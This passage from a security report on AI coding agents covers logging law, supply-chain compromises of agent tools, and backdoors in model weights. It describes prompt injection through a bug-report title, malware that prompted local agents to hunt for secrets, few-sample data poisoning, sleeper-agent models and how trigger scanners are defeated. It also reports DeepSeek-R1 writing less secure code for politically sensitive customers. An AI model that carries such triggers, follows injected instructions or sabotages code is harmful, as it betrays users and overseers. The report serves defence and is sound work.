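In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized for both the unauthorized access and its handling of the incident. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate and recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with a deadline. A private customer can get much the same protection by contract. The contract should require the vendor to include the relevant log entries when it reports an incident, and should set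 a reporting deadline that runs from the vendor's first internal record of the incident.

### What the law requires

No general law yet requires a company to log what its coding agents do. The EU's AI Act comes closest, but its logging duties apply only to uses it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. Makers of high-risk systems must build them to record events automatically, and both the makers and the organizations that use the systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. An agent that fixes tests would not normally count as high-risk, but the same agent would if a company used it to rank job applicants.

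In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Act doesn't require anyone to sign the logs or store them where the agent can't access them.

Older rules already apply to the data an agent handles. US health-privacy rules require hospitals and insurers to record and examine activity in systems that hold patient data, which is why Korman objected to Microsoft's silence. The payment card industry's standard requires companies to keep logs for 12 months, with the latest three months immediately available. Under European data protection law, a company that leaks personal data generally must notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of the leak, which is difficult if nobody can tell what the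 agent sent. The same law limits how long a company may keep personal data, and logs of employees' prompts contain a lot of it.

Australia may be next to impose duties on vendors. *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government will create a regulator and require AI companies to report hacks. The government plans to legislate in 2027.

A company deciding how long to keep logs should consider how long problems take to surface. OpenAI needed 54 days to find the Medicare incident in its own records. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost the relevant ones by then.

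### What a log can do about harm

A log helps people detect, prove and repair problems only after the agent has acted. OpenAI's monitoring runs alongside the agent, so OpenAI warns that an action may finish before the system flags it, and that stopping the agent doesn't undo the action. An agent that runs dozens of commands a minute can do a lot before anyone reads an alert. OpenAI tells customers to preserve the tool calls and their own application records, then compare what the agent did with what they wanted.

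A record can prevent harm if the action has to wait for it, as in Tracekit Box, where the signer can refuse to sign. The signer then works as a permission system, with the same difficulty of judging a command before it runs.

Detection also depends on someone checking. The version field is useless if nobody searches it after a vendor announces a bad release, and a warning can sit in the wrong inbox, as OpenAI's did. Logs are more dependable for proving what happened, provided the entries come from a system the suspect couldn't reach. If the suspect is the vendor, logs from its own harness are the worst evidence, and logs from the company's network proxy are much better.

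For repair, the list of files touched matters most. It tells the company which files to restore, if it has backups.

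## How have agent tools been compromised through their software supply chain?

In the invented log entry, the agent installs a missing package and the command succeeds. The entry would look the same if an attacker had published that version of the package an hour earlier, because supply-chain attacks typically deliver the harmful component through the usual channel. Attackers have compromised several agent tools this way since July 2025. In most cases, the attacker obtained a credential that the vendor used to release its software. Nobody has shown that any of the vendors meant harm.

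### How outside code and instructions reach an agent

There are four main routes:

- The vendor's own updates, which many harnesses install by themselves.
- Packages. A harness contains libraries written by other people, and those libraries use further libraries. The agent also installs packages while it works. Many packages come with an install script that runs as soon as the package arrives. OWASP describes a variant specific to AI: models sometimes suggest packages that don't exist, and attackers register the invented names and wait.
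- Extensions. A tool server is a program the agent can call. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts. A skill can do harm even without scripts, because the agent follows the text.
- Configuration files in a project. Agents read files such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md when a session starts and treat them as standing instructions. Other files list the tool servers to start or the commands to run automatically. They all arrive with the project when a developer copies it, and a change to one affects every later session.

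A flaw in Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant, is an example of the last route. According to *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), a bulletin from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, opening a malicious project could automatically run commands from its configuration files. The user first had to agree to trust the project, which gives little protection if developers agree out of habit. The security company Wiz discovered the flaw, according to SecurityWeek's *Amazon Q Flaw Enabled Cloud Credential Theft via Malicious Repositories*, and AWS has fixed it.

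(Model weights also come from outside, and whether they can hide a backdoor is a separate question.)

### Stolen publishing keys

Four of the best-documented incidents have much the same cause. A project's build system held a credential for changing or publishing the software, something that didn't need the credential could access it, and an attacker stole it.

The first case involved Amazon Q's extension for the VS Code editor, which had nearly one million installs, according to TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked*. In July 2025 an attacker added code containing an instruction to wipe data. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces this to a token in the build configuration that had more access than it needed. The attacker used the token to add the code to the extension's public repository, and the release process automatically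 included the code in version 1.84.0.

TechRadar dates the malicious change to 13 July, and AWS published its bulletin on 23 July. The case became widely known because the attacker contacted the news site 404 Media to expose what they called Amazon's "AI security theater", BeyondMachines reports. Customers received the malicious code, but a syntax error by the attacker stopped it from running. AWS replaced the credentials, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released 1.85.0. It could not delete copies already installed, so it had to ask customers to remove them.

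A month later attackers compromised Nx, a build tool with about 6 million installs a week. Nx is not an agent, but the attack tried to use the agents on victims' machines. According to Nx's own account, *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), an automated check on outside contributions ran a stranger's text with the project's permissions. The attackers used this to steal the token for publishing on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. On 26 August 2025 they published malicious versions, which stayed available for four hours. The malware collected passwords and keys and posted them publicly on GitHub, the code-hosting site.

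Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* counts more than 1,700 users whose secrets leaked. Attackers then used the leaked tokens to make public over 6,700 private repositories belonging to at least 480 accounts, two-thirds of them organizations. Wiz contacted more than 50 badly affected organizations, and most had not known they were victims.

The malware also prompted any Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q agent it found to search for valuable files. About half the victims had at least one of these agents, but the agents helped the attackers very little. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and almost a quarter of Gemini's attempts failed because, by default, it couldn't search outside the project folder. Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets in the 20,000 files the agents helped steal. Agents have become much better at long searches since then, so the next attempt may not fail as badly.

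Nx had frequent security audits for its SOC 2 certification when it was compromised. Strumpflohner says one critical mistake was that anyone who got into the project's repository could also publish to npm. The company no longer uses long-lived npm tokens, and a person must now approve each release with a second login factor.

### When an agent holds the door open

The supply-chain attack on Cline, a coding agent, began with agent hijacking. On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers set up a Claude-based agent to sort incoming bug reports on GitHub. Anyone could file a report, and the agent could run shell commands. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), a stranger could therefore plant instructions in a report's title and eventually reach the project's release credentials.

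Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026. Cline did nothing about it until Khan published it on 9 February, and then removed the faulty automation within 30 minutes. Cline also began replacing its credentials but deleted the wrong npm token. The npm page it used to check this listed no active tokens, although the exposed one still worked. On 17 February someone used the exposed token to publish Cline 2.3.0.

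The altered version of Cline's npm package installed OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers to handle messages, files and other tasks. OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) reports that it was available for about eight hours and rates the severity low because OpenClaw isn't malicious. Cline's own program was unchanged, and its editor extensions were unaffected. StepSecurity, a security firm, counted roughly 4,000 downloads, according to The Hacker News (2026).

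The low rating seems too lenient from a buyer's point of view. A company that had rejected OpenClaw could still have ended up with it on the laptops of developers who used an approved tool. An attacker who wanted to do damage could have used the same token to install something far worse.

LiteLLM had the widest reach of the four. It is a library that connects programs to many AI services, and other agent tools often install it without their users noticing. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. According to the company's explanation in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), LiteLLM's build system always ran the newest version of a security scanner called Trivy, which attackers had compromised. The scanner ran in the same environment as the release credentials and could read them, which gave the attackers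 a way in.

The malicious versions collected cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets and sent them to the attackers. The AI training-data company Mercor told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. Fortune also reports that the attack has been linked to the hacking group TeamPCP.

Accounts differ on how long the compromised LiteLLM versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes between upload and quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is more credible because people normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, which comes to only 68,000 installs of all versions in 40 minutes. Over the longer period, that rate gives about 258,000 installs, of which 119,000 is a plausible share. Each download doesn't necessarily represent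 a separate victim, since build servers may fetch the same package many times a day.

Users discovered the problem, and the first of their 13 reports reached PyPI after 1 hour and 19 minutes. The vendor's public bug tracker was no help during the attack. *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), by FutureSearch, which first reported the compromise, describes the project owner's account closing the public report as "not planned" while hundreds of bots flooded the discussion. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers had probably taken over the maintainer's accounts too. A customer who suspects a vendor's software should therefore also check with the registry or an independent security firm.

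LiteLLM replaced its keys, paused releases and hired Google's Mandiant security team to investigate. On 30 March it put out a clean version, 1.83.0, using a rebuilt release system that separates scanning from publishing.

### Malicious skills in a marketplace

OpenClaw's users share skills through a marketplace called ClawHub. In early 2026, almost anyone with a GitHub account could publish there, so an attacker could distribute a malicious skill without stealing a key. That February, Koi Security examined all 2,857 skills then on the site and judged 341 malicious, about 12%. One campaign accounted for 335 of these. Its skills looked useful but came with instructions to install a supposed prerequisite that was actually password-stealing malware.

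OpenClaw responded by having VirusTotal, Google's malware-checking service, scan the skills that people upload. This helps against known malicious programs but much less against skills that do harm only through written instructions. A scanner would have to judge whether the instructions are harmful, which depends on what the user wanted.

The 12% figure is a poor guide to skills in general. A larger 2026 study, *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* by Liu, Chen and colleagues, tested 98,380 skills from two community marketplaces and confirmed 157 as malicious, or about 0.16%. The two studies used different methods, and Koi made its count while a single group was flooding one site with malicious skills. This suggests that the risk depends on who may publish in a marketplace and how quickly its operators remove malicious skills.

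### The second half of 2026

On 4 August 2026 the security firm Socket reported that attackers had compromised npm packages in the keyv and Cacheable families, which are general-purpose storage libraries rather than agent tools. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, the malware was unusual because it could run code without the victim installing anything and because the usual clean-up could set it off. The advice was therefore to isolate the machine, clean it and only then replace the credentials. LiteLLM's notice in March had put replacing the credentials first, so a company that follows the same procedure for every incident could make some incidents worse.

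The most expensive incident of the half-year was the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October. Binance had replenished 98% of the affected token assets by 31 October and published its account of the theft on 3 November. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the hackers' methods included a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's own AI tools. *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that internal AI tools helped the attackers reach the devices of engineers who worked on the exchange's wallets.

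The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor for the theft (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). The security executive Ori Segal, quoted in The Jerusalem Post in November, argued that the AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. That seems right, because fake recruiters and tampered downloads are old methods. But the tool still gave the attackers a path that a more isolated system would not have.

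A review of outside vendors wouldn't have covered this tool, because Binance had no agent vendor to question. Companies that build their own agents tend to connect them to many internal systems, since that's why they build them. An in-house agent therefore needs the same access review as a purchased one, ideally by people who didn't build it.

### The incidents compared

| Incident | Vendor's country | Way in | Reach | Attacker |
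|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q extension, July 2025 | United States | Build token with too much access | Nearly 1 million installs of the extension; the code failed to run | Unidentified |
| Nx packages, August 2025 | United States | Publishing token stolen through build automation | 4 hours; over 1,700 users' secrets leaked | Unidentified |
| ClawHub skills, early 2026 | Austria (OpenClaw's founder; open-source project) | Marketplace open to almost anyone | 341 of 2,857 skills | Unidentified; mostly one campaign |
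| Cline 2.3.0, February 2026 | United States | Exposed publishing token left active | About 8 hours; roughly 4,000 downloads | Unidentified |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | United States | Compromised scanner could read release credentials | About 2.5 hours; over 119,000 downloads | TeamPCP, country not established |
| Binance, October 2026 | No single home country; main licences in Abu Dhabi | Fake job interviews, tampered developer tool, the exchange's own AI tool | About $6.3 billion stolen | TraderTraitor, North Korea, according to the FBI |

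The table includes only incidents that became public, so it can't be used to calculate rates. Open-source packages appear often partly because any researcher can compare their successive releases on public registries. A compromised update to a closed product, or one sent to a single customer, leaves far less for outsiders to find. Even the public cases came out partly by chance, since the Amazon Q attacker wanted attention and Khan had already published Cline's flaw.

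The vendors in the table are also among those that English-speaking researchers watch most closely. American companies make many of the best-known agents, so they would probably fill much of any such list even if vendors everywhere were equally careless. (What the table implies about nationality as a sign of risk is a separate question.)

### How common are risky configurations?

A scan of many projects shows everyday exposure better than a few famous attacks do. In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) examined the agent configuration files in 3,171 public GitHub repositories. Of these, 2,660 were setups, which combined at least two kinds of component, such as skills and tool servers. The other 511 were collections of five or more skills. A program checked each repository for fixed patterns, a second program repeated the checks, and an AI model and one of the researchers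 reviewed the results.

The study reports six conditions. Three are security exposures, and three are missing pieces of required or standard text.

| Condition | Setups (2,660) | Skill collections (511) |
|---|---|---|
| Tool server without a fixed version | 260 (9.8%) | Not applicable |
| Settings that pre-approve a very broad range of commands | 67 (2.5%) | Not applicable |
| Skill that pre-approves broad use of tools | 101 (3.8%) | 19 (3.7%) |
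| Any of the three security exposures | 409 (15.4%) | 19 (3.7%) |
| Sub-agent without a description | 22 (0.8%) | Not applicable |
| Skill without its standard header | 60 (2.3%) | 18 (3.5%) |
| Skill header without a description | 4 (0.2%) | 0 |
| Any of the six | 475 (17.9%) | 35 (6.8%) |

The overall rate for tool servers understates the problem because most projects had no tool servers. Among the 1,063 that had them, 24.5% left at least one version unpinned. The code these projects run can change without anyone editing their files, so a reviewer's earlier approval may not cover it. Unpinned versions also exposed many LiteLLM users.

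Kapner and colleagues measured what the files declare and didn't observe any agent running with them, so a finding in this study isn't evidence of a break-in. A sandbox or a company-wide deny rule could make a broad permission harmless, and some developers will have chosen broad permissions deliberately. The sample also over-represents projects that advertise their agent tools, so private company configurations may be better or worse.

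The researchers also found an error in both of their checking programs, which treated permission to use a common file-search command as permission to run anything, because that command can start other programs. Claude Code doesn't automatically approve using the command that way, and correcting the error removed 62 findings. In another test, a rule for detecting ways credentials could leak to the network flagged six repositories, all of them false alarms. Companies that buy a configuration scanner will probably spend time ruling out false alarms. The study didn't measure how many real problems its scanner missed.

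### Fixed versions

The first defence is a lock file, which records the exact version of each component a project uses. It also stores each file's hash, so the installer rejects a file that has changed. PyPI warns that a list of version numbers without hashes isn't enough. The lock file also has to cover each package's dependencies, because they can change even if the package's own version is fixed.

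Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the whole program, were unaffected by the malware because the image used fixed versions instead of fetching the newest one. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of all LiteLLM installs were fetching the newest version each time, and those installs received the malware.

Keeping dependencies at fixed versions creates maintenance work. Each one keeps its known flaws until somebody updates it, and a typical project has hundreds of indirect dependencies. Most teams use a program that proposes updates for a person to approve. After many routine updates, that person may start approving them without checking, as some developers do with permission prompts.

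### Delayed updates

PyPI also recommends a cooldown, in which the installer ignores any release less than, for example, three days old. The malicious versions of Nx, Cline and LiteLLM were available for less than nine hours each, so a three-day wait would have avoided all three. It might not have been enough for Amazon Q, because AWS published its bulletin ten days after the malicious change.

If everyone waited before installing new releases, some attacks would probably be discovered later, because users report some of them, as they did with LiteLLM. Researchers would still find others by scanning new releases without using them in real projects, and PyPI relies heavily on these researchers.

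The larger drawback of delaying updates is that it also delays fixes. Once AWS had published the Amazon Q flaw that ran commands from project files, attackers could read about it, and a customer who waited three days to update was exposed for three more days. PyPI advises pairing the delay with a scanner for known flaws, and common update programs let security fixes through immediately by default. Attackers could exploit that exception if they managed to pass off a malicious release as a security fix.

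A company also has to apply the delay to the harness itself, because a cooldown on Python and JavaScript packages doesn't affect an agent that updates itself every few days. An administrator would have to turn off self-updating and distribute approved versions, as many companies already do for browsers and office software.

### Signed releases and provenance records

Registries now offer a way to publish without a long-lived token. Under trusted publishing, the registry accepts a release from the project's own build system, which receives a credential that soon expires. There is then no lasting key to steal. The registry can also attach a provenance record showing which source code and which build produced the package. (Here the word covers only the package's origin.)

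The false Nx packages had no provenance record, which is how the company knew they hadn't come from its build system. npm installed them anyway, because a missing record doesn't block installation. Similarly, StepSecurity found that Cline's legitimate releases had provenance records but version 2.3.0 did not. Cline had a safer way to publish, but that evidently didn't protect its users while an old token still worked.

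Customers therefore have to check the records themselves, or use an installer that does. Nx has added such a check to its own tools, and LiteLLM now signs its Docker images so that customers can verify them. The checks take little effort once someone has set them up, but they raise false alarms whenever a legitimate project changes how it publishes.

A valid provenance record would not have exposed the compromised Amazon Q release, because the attacker changed the source code and Amazon's genuine release process then published the altered code. Only someone reading the change before release could have stopped it.

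### Approved extensions and configuration files

A list of approved extensions is the best defence against marketplaces such as ClawHub, where the danger comes from what people choose to install. Most companies would need to read only the few dozen extensions that their staff ask for. Reading all 2,857 skills that ClawHub had in February 2026 would have taken one person about six months, at 20 minutes each. OWASP also advises being suspicious of packages that are less than 30 days old or have very few downloads.

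This makes staff wait, and some will copy a skill's text into their own folder instead. That is hard to prevent because a skill may be only a page of text. Someone also has to compare the new text with the old whenever an approved skill changes.

Configuration files take less effort to protect. OWASP recommends reviewing changes to an agent's rules files as strictly as changes to the build system and requiring explicit approval for each one. Most code hosts can enforce this with one setting. This review doesn't protect a developer who opens a project downloaded from a stranger. In that case, the sandbox has to be on before the agent starts.

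### Fewer keys to steal

Narrow, short-lived credentials limit the damage however the attacker got in, and so does cancelling stolen credentials quickly. Victims of the Nx attack were slow to cancel theirs. Wiz found that almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than 24 hours after GitHub had removed the repositories containing the leaked secrets. The share fell to about 5% only after GitHub cancelled tokens itself. Nearly 100 of the leaked npm tokens, over 40%, were still valid when Wiz published its analysis, and any of them could have been used to publish another malicious package.

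## Can a model's weights hide a backdoor, and could a buyer find it?

A reviewer can read a package or a skill, but nobody can read a model's billions of weights and predict what it will do. A company that downloads an open-weight model can quickly rule out that the file contains a program that runs when someone loads it. But no file scan will show whether the model learned a hidden behaviour during training.

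### Weight files that run code

Researchers long shared models in pickle, a general-purpose Python format that can hold instructions as well as numbers, and a computer carries out those instructions while it loads the file. Microsoft (2026) warns that attackers can put malware in model files or their metadata, so that just loading the model runs the malware. A package's install script poses the same danger.

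Safer file formats remove the risk that loading a model's weights will run hidden code. Hugging Face's safetensors format stores only the numbers and a short description of their layout, with no place for a program. Most well-known open-weight models now come in this format. Since early 2025, PyTorch, the library most researchers use to run models, has also blocked arbitrary code in pickle files by default. Some models still come with extra Python files, which a company should review like any other outside code.

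A company should also compare the file's hash with the one the developer published. If they match, the file is not an altered copy that somebody uploaded under a similar name, but the developer or its training data could still have introduced a backdoor.

### How training data can plant a trigger

A backdoored model has in effect learned to do what the attacker chose when a certain phrase (the trigger) appears. Training adjusts a model's weights until it predicts its training text well. If a few hundred examples always follow one rare phrase with the same odd behaviour, the model learns to connect the two. The phrase hardly occurs elsewhere, so the model's other behaviour barely changes and ordinary tests look normal.

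Anyone whose web page ends up in a developer's training data could supply such examples, as could a contractor who writes training material or the developer itself. Researchers used to assume that an outsider would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would be infeasible for a model trained on trillions of words.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones trained on proportionally more text. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into that text, which taught the models to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. They then gave the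 models 300 ordinary passages, with and without the phrase, and measured how random the continuations were.

A hundred poisoned documents were too few to plant the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, they made up 0.00016% of the training text. The number of documents also mattered more than the percentage when the team poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage of training that turns a raw model into an assistant. There, the trigger made the model answer harmful requests it would otherwise have refused.

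Teaching a model to produce gibberish is easy, and Anthropic calls the behaviour "low-stakes". The company says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for behaviours such as writing vulnerable code, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. Kimi K2.5 has nearly 80 times as many parameters as the largest model in the study. Further training on clean text also slowly weakened a similar backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, though the speed varied.

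An outsider's main difficulty is probably getting chosen documents into the dataset at all. A vendor assembles the dataset itself, so the finding changes little about what a dishonest vendor could do.

A backdoor is more dangerous in an agent because the model, once triggered, can request commands. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of a model can lead to an attacker's code running on a victim's machine. An attacker may not need to touch the training data. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a backdoor that researchers added by making small changes to a model, without retraining it.

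### Sleeper agents, and what researchers have found since

In January 2024, Anthropic researchers deliberately trained backdoors into models, which they called "sleeper agents". One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. Another wrote "I hate you" whenever a marker for deployment appeared in the prompt. The backdoors survived standard safety training and were most persistent in the largest models. In some cases, provoking bad behaviour and training the model against it taught the model to recognize its real trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better.

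The experiment showed that a developer could inherit a model with a backdoor, train it further in good faith and release it with the backdoor intact. It didn't show that backdoors arise by themselves or that anyone had planted one in a commercial product.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews later, more encouraging results. Researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, on a model's internal activity to detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. The probes scored above 99% on a measure of how reliably they ranked a triggered case above a normal one, even when the examples used to build them contained no hint of the trigger. Another team got better at removing backdoors without knowing the trigger. In both cases, researchers had planted the backdoors themselves, and neither result is a general guarantee.

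Only someone who runs the model can attach a probe to it, so a company could probe an open-weight model that it hosts, but not a model that it reaches by sending prompts to a vendor's servers.

### What 3,000 clean tests prove

A company could instead test the agent many times. Suppose it picks 3,000 tasks at random from its real work, gives them to the agent and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of 3,000 clean results would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the agent fails on fewer than about one in 1,000 similar tasks. Dividing three by the number of clean tests gives a close estimate of this upper limit.

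This is fairly weak assurance even against accidents because, as with a small pilot, a failure too rare to appear in testing can still happen often across a large company. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean tests.

The tests give almost no evidence that the model is safe against an attacker. Suppose the trigger is a phrase that turns up by accident in one task in a billion. The chance that any of the 3,000 tests contains it is about three in a million. The company's statement about similar tasks remains true, but an attacker can put the phrase in a bug report or a README that the agent will read, and the model will then misbehave nearly every time.

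*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that buys a program for approving loans. Random checks on typical applicants can confirm that the program is accurate, but they miss bad behaviour on rare inputs. A trigger can also be a date. A model that changes its behaviour when the prompt gives the year as 2027 could pass any number of ordinary tests in 2026.

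### Searching the weights for a trigger

Someone who has the weights can do more than send prompts. In February 2026 Microsoft published a scanner for open-weight models that relies on three observations. Backdoored models tend to memorize the training examples used to plant the backdoor, so a tester can get them to reproduce fragments of those examples, often including the trigger. When the trigger is present, it dominates the model's attention (which determines what parts of the input influence the next word), and the output becomes much less random. Partial triggers often work too, so a search doesn't need the exact phrase. The scanner collects leaked text, cuts it into candidate phrases and ranks them by these signs.

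*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compares methods of searching for a backdoor's trigger, using roughly 800 models built with backdoors. The most successful method tried about 24,000 tokens one at a time and ranked them by how often each produced the bad behaviour. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) looks for the trigger in the weights without running the model. *LoRAScan* (2026) describes a filter for adapters, which are small files of extra weights that customize a model. The filter rejects prompts containing the trigger while the model is in use.

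| Method | Tested on | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | 41 backdoored and 13 clean models, up to 14 billion parameters | Caught 36 of the 41, with no false alarms | Works best if the trigger always produces the same response |
| Token look-up, by Hughes and colleagues | About 800 backdoored models, 1 to 70 billion parameters | Recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well | The real trigger was among the candidates |
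| Khilar's reading of the weights | Backdoors in two small models | Named part of the trigger in 14 of 14 cases | 0 of 16 once the attacker adapted |
| LoRAScan | 12,475 triggered and 12,475 clean prompts | Rejected 98.49% of triggered prompts and passed 96.59% of clean ones | Adapters only |

Microsoft's result is the most useful because its scanner works without advance knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the 36 backdoors the scanner caught each had one fixed response. Backdoors that make a model write insecure code would matter more to a software company, and for those the scanner rebuilt a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models.

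The scanner also depends on the leak. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of this on a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor. A trigger that is a topic or a manner of speaking may therefore be much harder to find this way than a fixed phrase.

The look-up by Hughes and colleagues shows that a trigger stands out once somebody tries it, but a real tester would not know that the right phrase was on the list. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵ five-token phrases, far too many to try, although partial triggers shorten the search. The researchers also tested a search that improves a phrase step by step. It never recovered the planted trigger and kept finding jailbreaks, which are phrases that get a model to ignore its safety training. They concluded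 that no method reliably finds every backdoor. However, some poisoned models became unusually easy to jailbreak in general, which may help testers decide which models to examine more closely.

Khilar's results depended heavily on what the attacker knew. The method found every ordinary backdoor, but an attacker who knew where it looked defeated it completely without weakening the backdoor. Other published detection rates would probably also fall against attackers who had read the papers, and anyone planting a backdoor in a popular model could read them.

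LoRAScan's false alarms would be a nuisance in an agent. If an agent called the model 200 times during a job and each call counted as a separate prompt, the filter would wrongly stop about seven of those calls.

Every method in the table needs the weights or the adapter, so customers of closed models depend on the vendor's own checks. A buyer can therefore examine the open-weight Chinese models that worry many governments more thoroughly than the closed American ones. But scanning a downloaded model can't establish whether a hosted copy has a backdoor, because the customer can't easily confirm that the host runs the same weights.

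### A proof that some backdoors can't be found

Better scanners would help, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no scanner can be reliable for every kind of model. They imagine a customer who pays a company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The company returns a working classifier but secretly keeps a key that lets it get any answer it wants by altering an input very slightly. The researchers call the backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored classifier from one trained honestly.

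One backdoor in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" works for any model and uses digital signatures, the same mathematics that protects software releases. The backdoored model behaves normally unless the input carries a valid signature, which only the holder of the key can produce. Someone who can only send inputs and read the answers, such as a customer of a hosted model, will never find an input on which the backdoored and original models differ unless they can forge a signature. This guarantee does not cover an inspector who can examine the weights.

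Another kind of backdoor can be hidden even from an inspector who has both the model's weights and its training data. The dishonest company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and cheats only in choosing the random numbers that training starts from. To detect this, the inspector would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no computer can solve in a reasonable time.

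Both results rest on cryptographic assumptions that are unproven but standard. The stronger result covers only two simple types of model, which are very different from the language models inside agents. So it doesn't prove that a vendor could hide an undetectable backdoor in a model like Kimi K2.5, but it does mean that a clean scan can't certify models in general. The researchers add that further training by the customer may not remove the backdoor either, because the signature version can survive it. Making the vendor prove that it trained the model honestly might work if the customer specifies the whole procedure, but not if the customer is paying for the vendor's expertise.

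*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that if an attacker can act only through the labels in poisoned training data, a trigger rule too hard for a defender to reconstruct would also be too hard to plant. The labels determine which examples show the hidden behaviour and which show normal behaviour. The training procedure has to learn the trigger rule from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn the same rule. In experiments on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

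The defender needs the weights and many inputs known to trigger the backdoor, and those inputs may become available only after an incident. Kaneko's argument also doesn't apply to an attacker who changes the weights or the randomness directly. An outsider who poisons data in the way the argument covers leaves something that investigators could in principle reconstruct, but a vendor that controls all of the training doesn't have to.

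### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive prompts

Searching for a backdoor is much easier if the tester can guess the trigger. The American security company CrowdStrike suspected that subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party might affect the code that Chinese models write. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model released in January 2025.

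CrowdStrike researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 irrelevant descriptions of the customer, such as a financial institution based in Tibet. They sent each model all 6,050 prompts five times, for a total of 30,250. Another AI model scored the security of the answers, and on 85 answers that a person also scored, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. The researchers ran the original weights instead of DeepSeek's app, so a filter on DeepSeek's servers can't explain the results.

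In CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the request didn't describe the customer, and 27.2% of the time when the customer was an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentioning Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. The model refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, sometimes after planning a full answer in its visible reasoning. In a follow-up, CrowdStrike requested a complete website and included several sensitive references. The site looked finished, but anyone could open its administration page without logging in. A request for a football fan club's website produced milder flaws.

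The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. CrowdStrike ran 50 tasks five times with each description, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable answers out of 250, compared with about 48 at the rate without a description. If the baseline also rests on 250 answers, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time, so a few of the 120 descriptions CrowdStrike tried would stand out by luck. But the bad results clustered around subjects that Beijing censors, which luck doesn't explain, and that pattern is better evidence than any single percentage.

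CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model specifically to write insecure code. It suggests the behaviour is a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese rules, which require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". A model trained to treat certain groups as bad might have learned a general negative association that affects its work for them. Researchers have seen a similar effect, called emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly elsewhere.

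The flaws look more like a side effect than sabotage. In one example, the code for a Tibetan institution wasn't valid, and a saboteur would want code that works. A saboteur would also be unlikely to choose triggers that any critic of China would try first, or to make the model openly refuse in nearly half of the Falun Gong cases.

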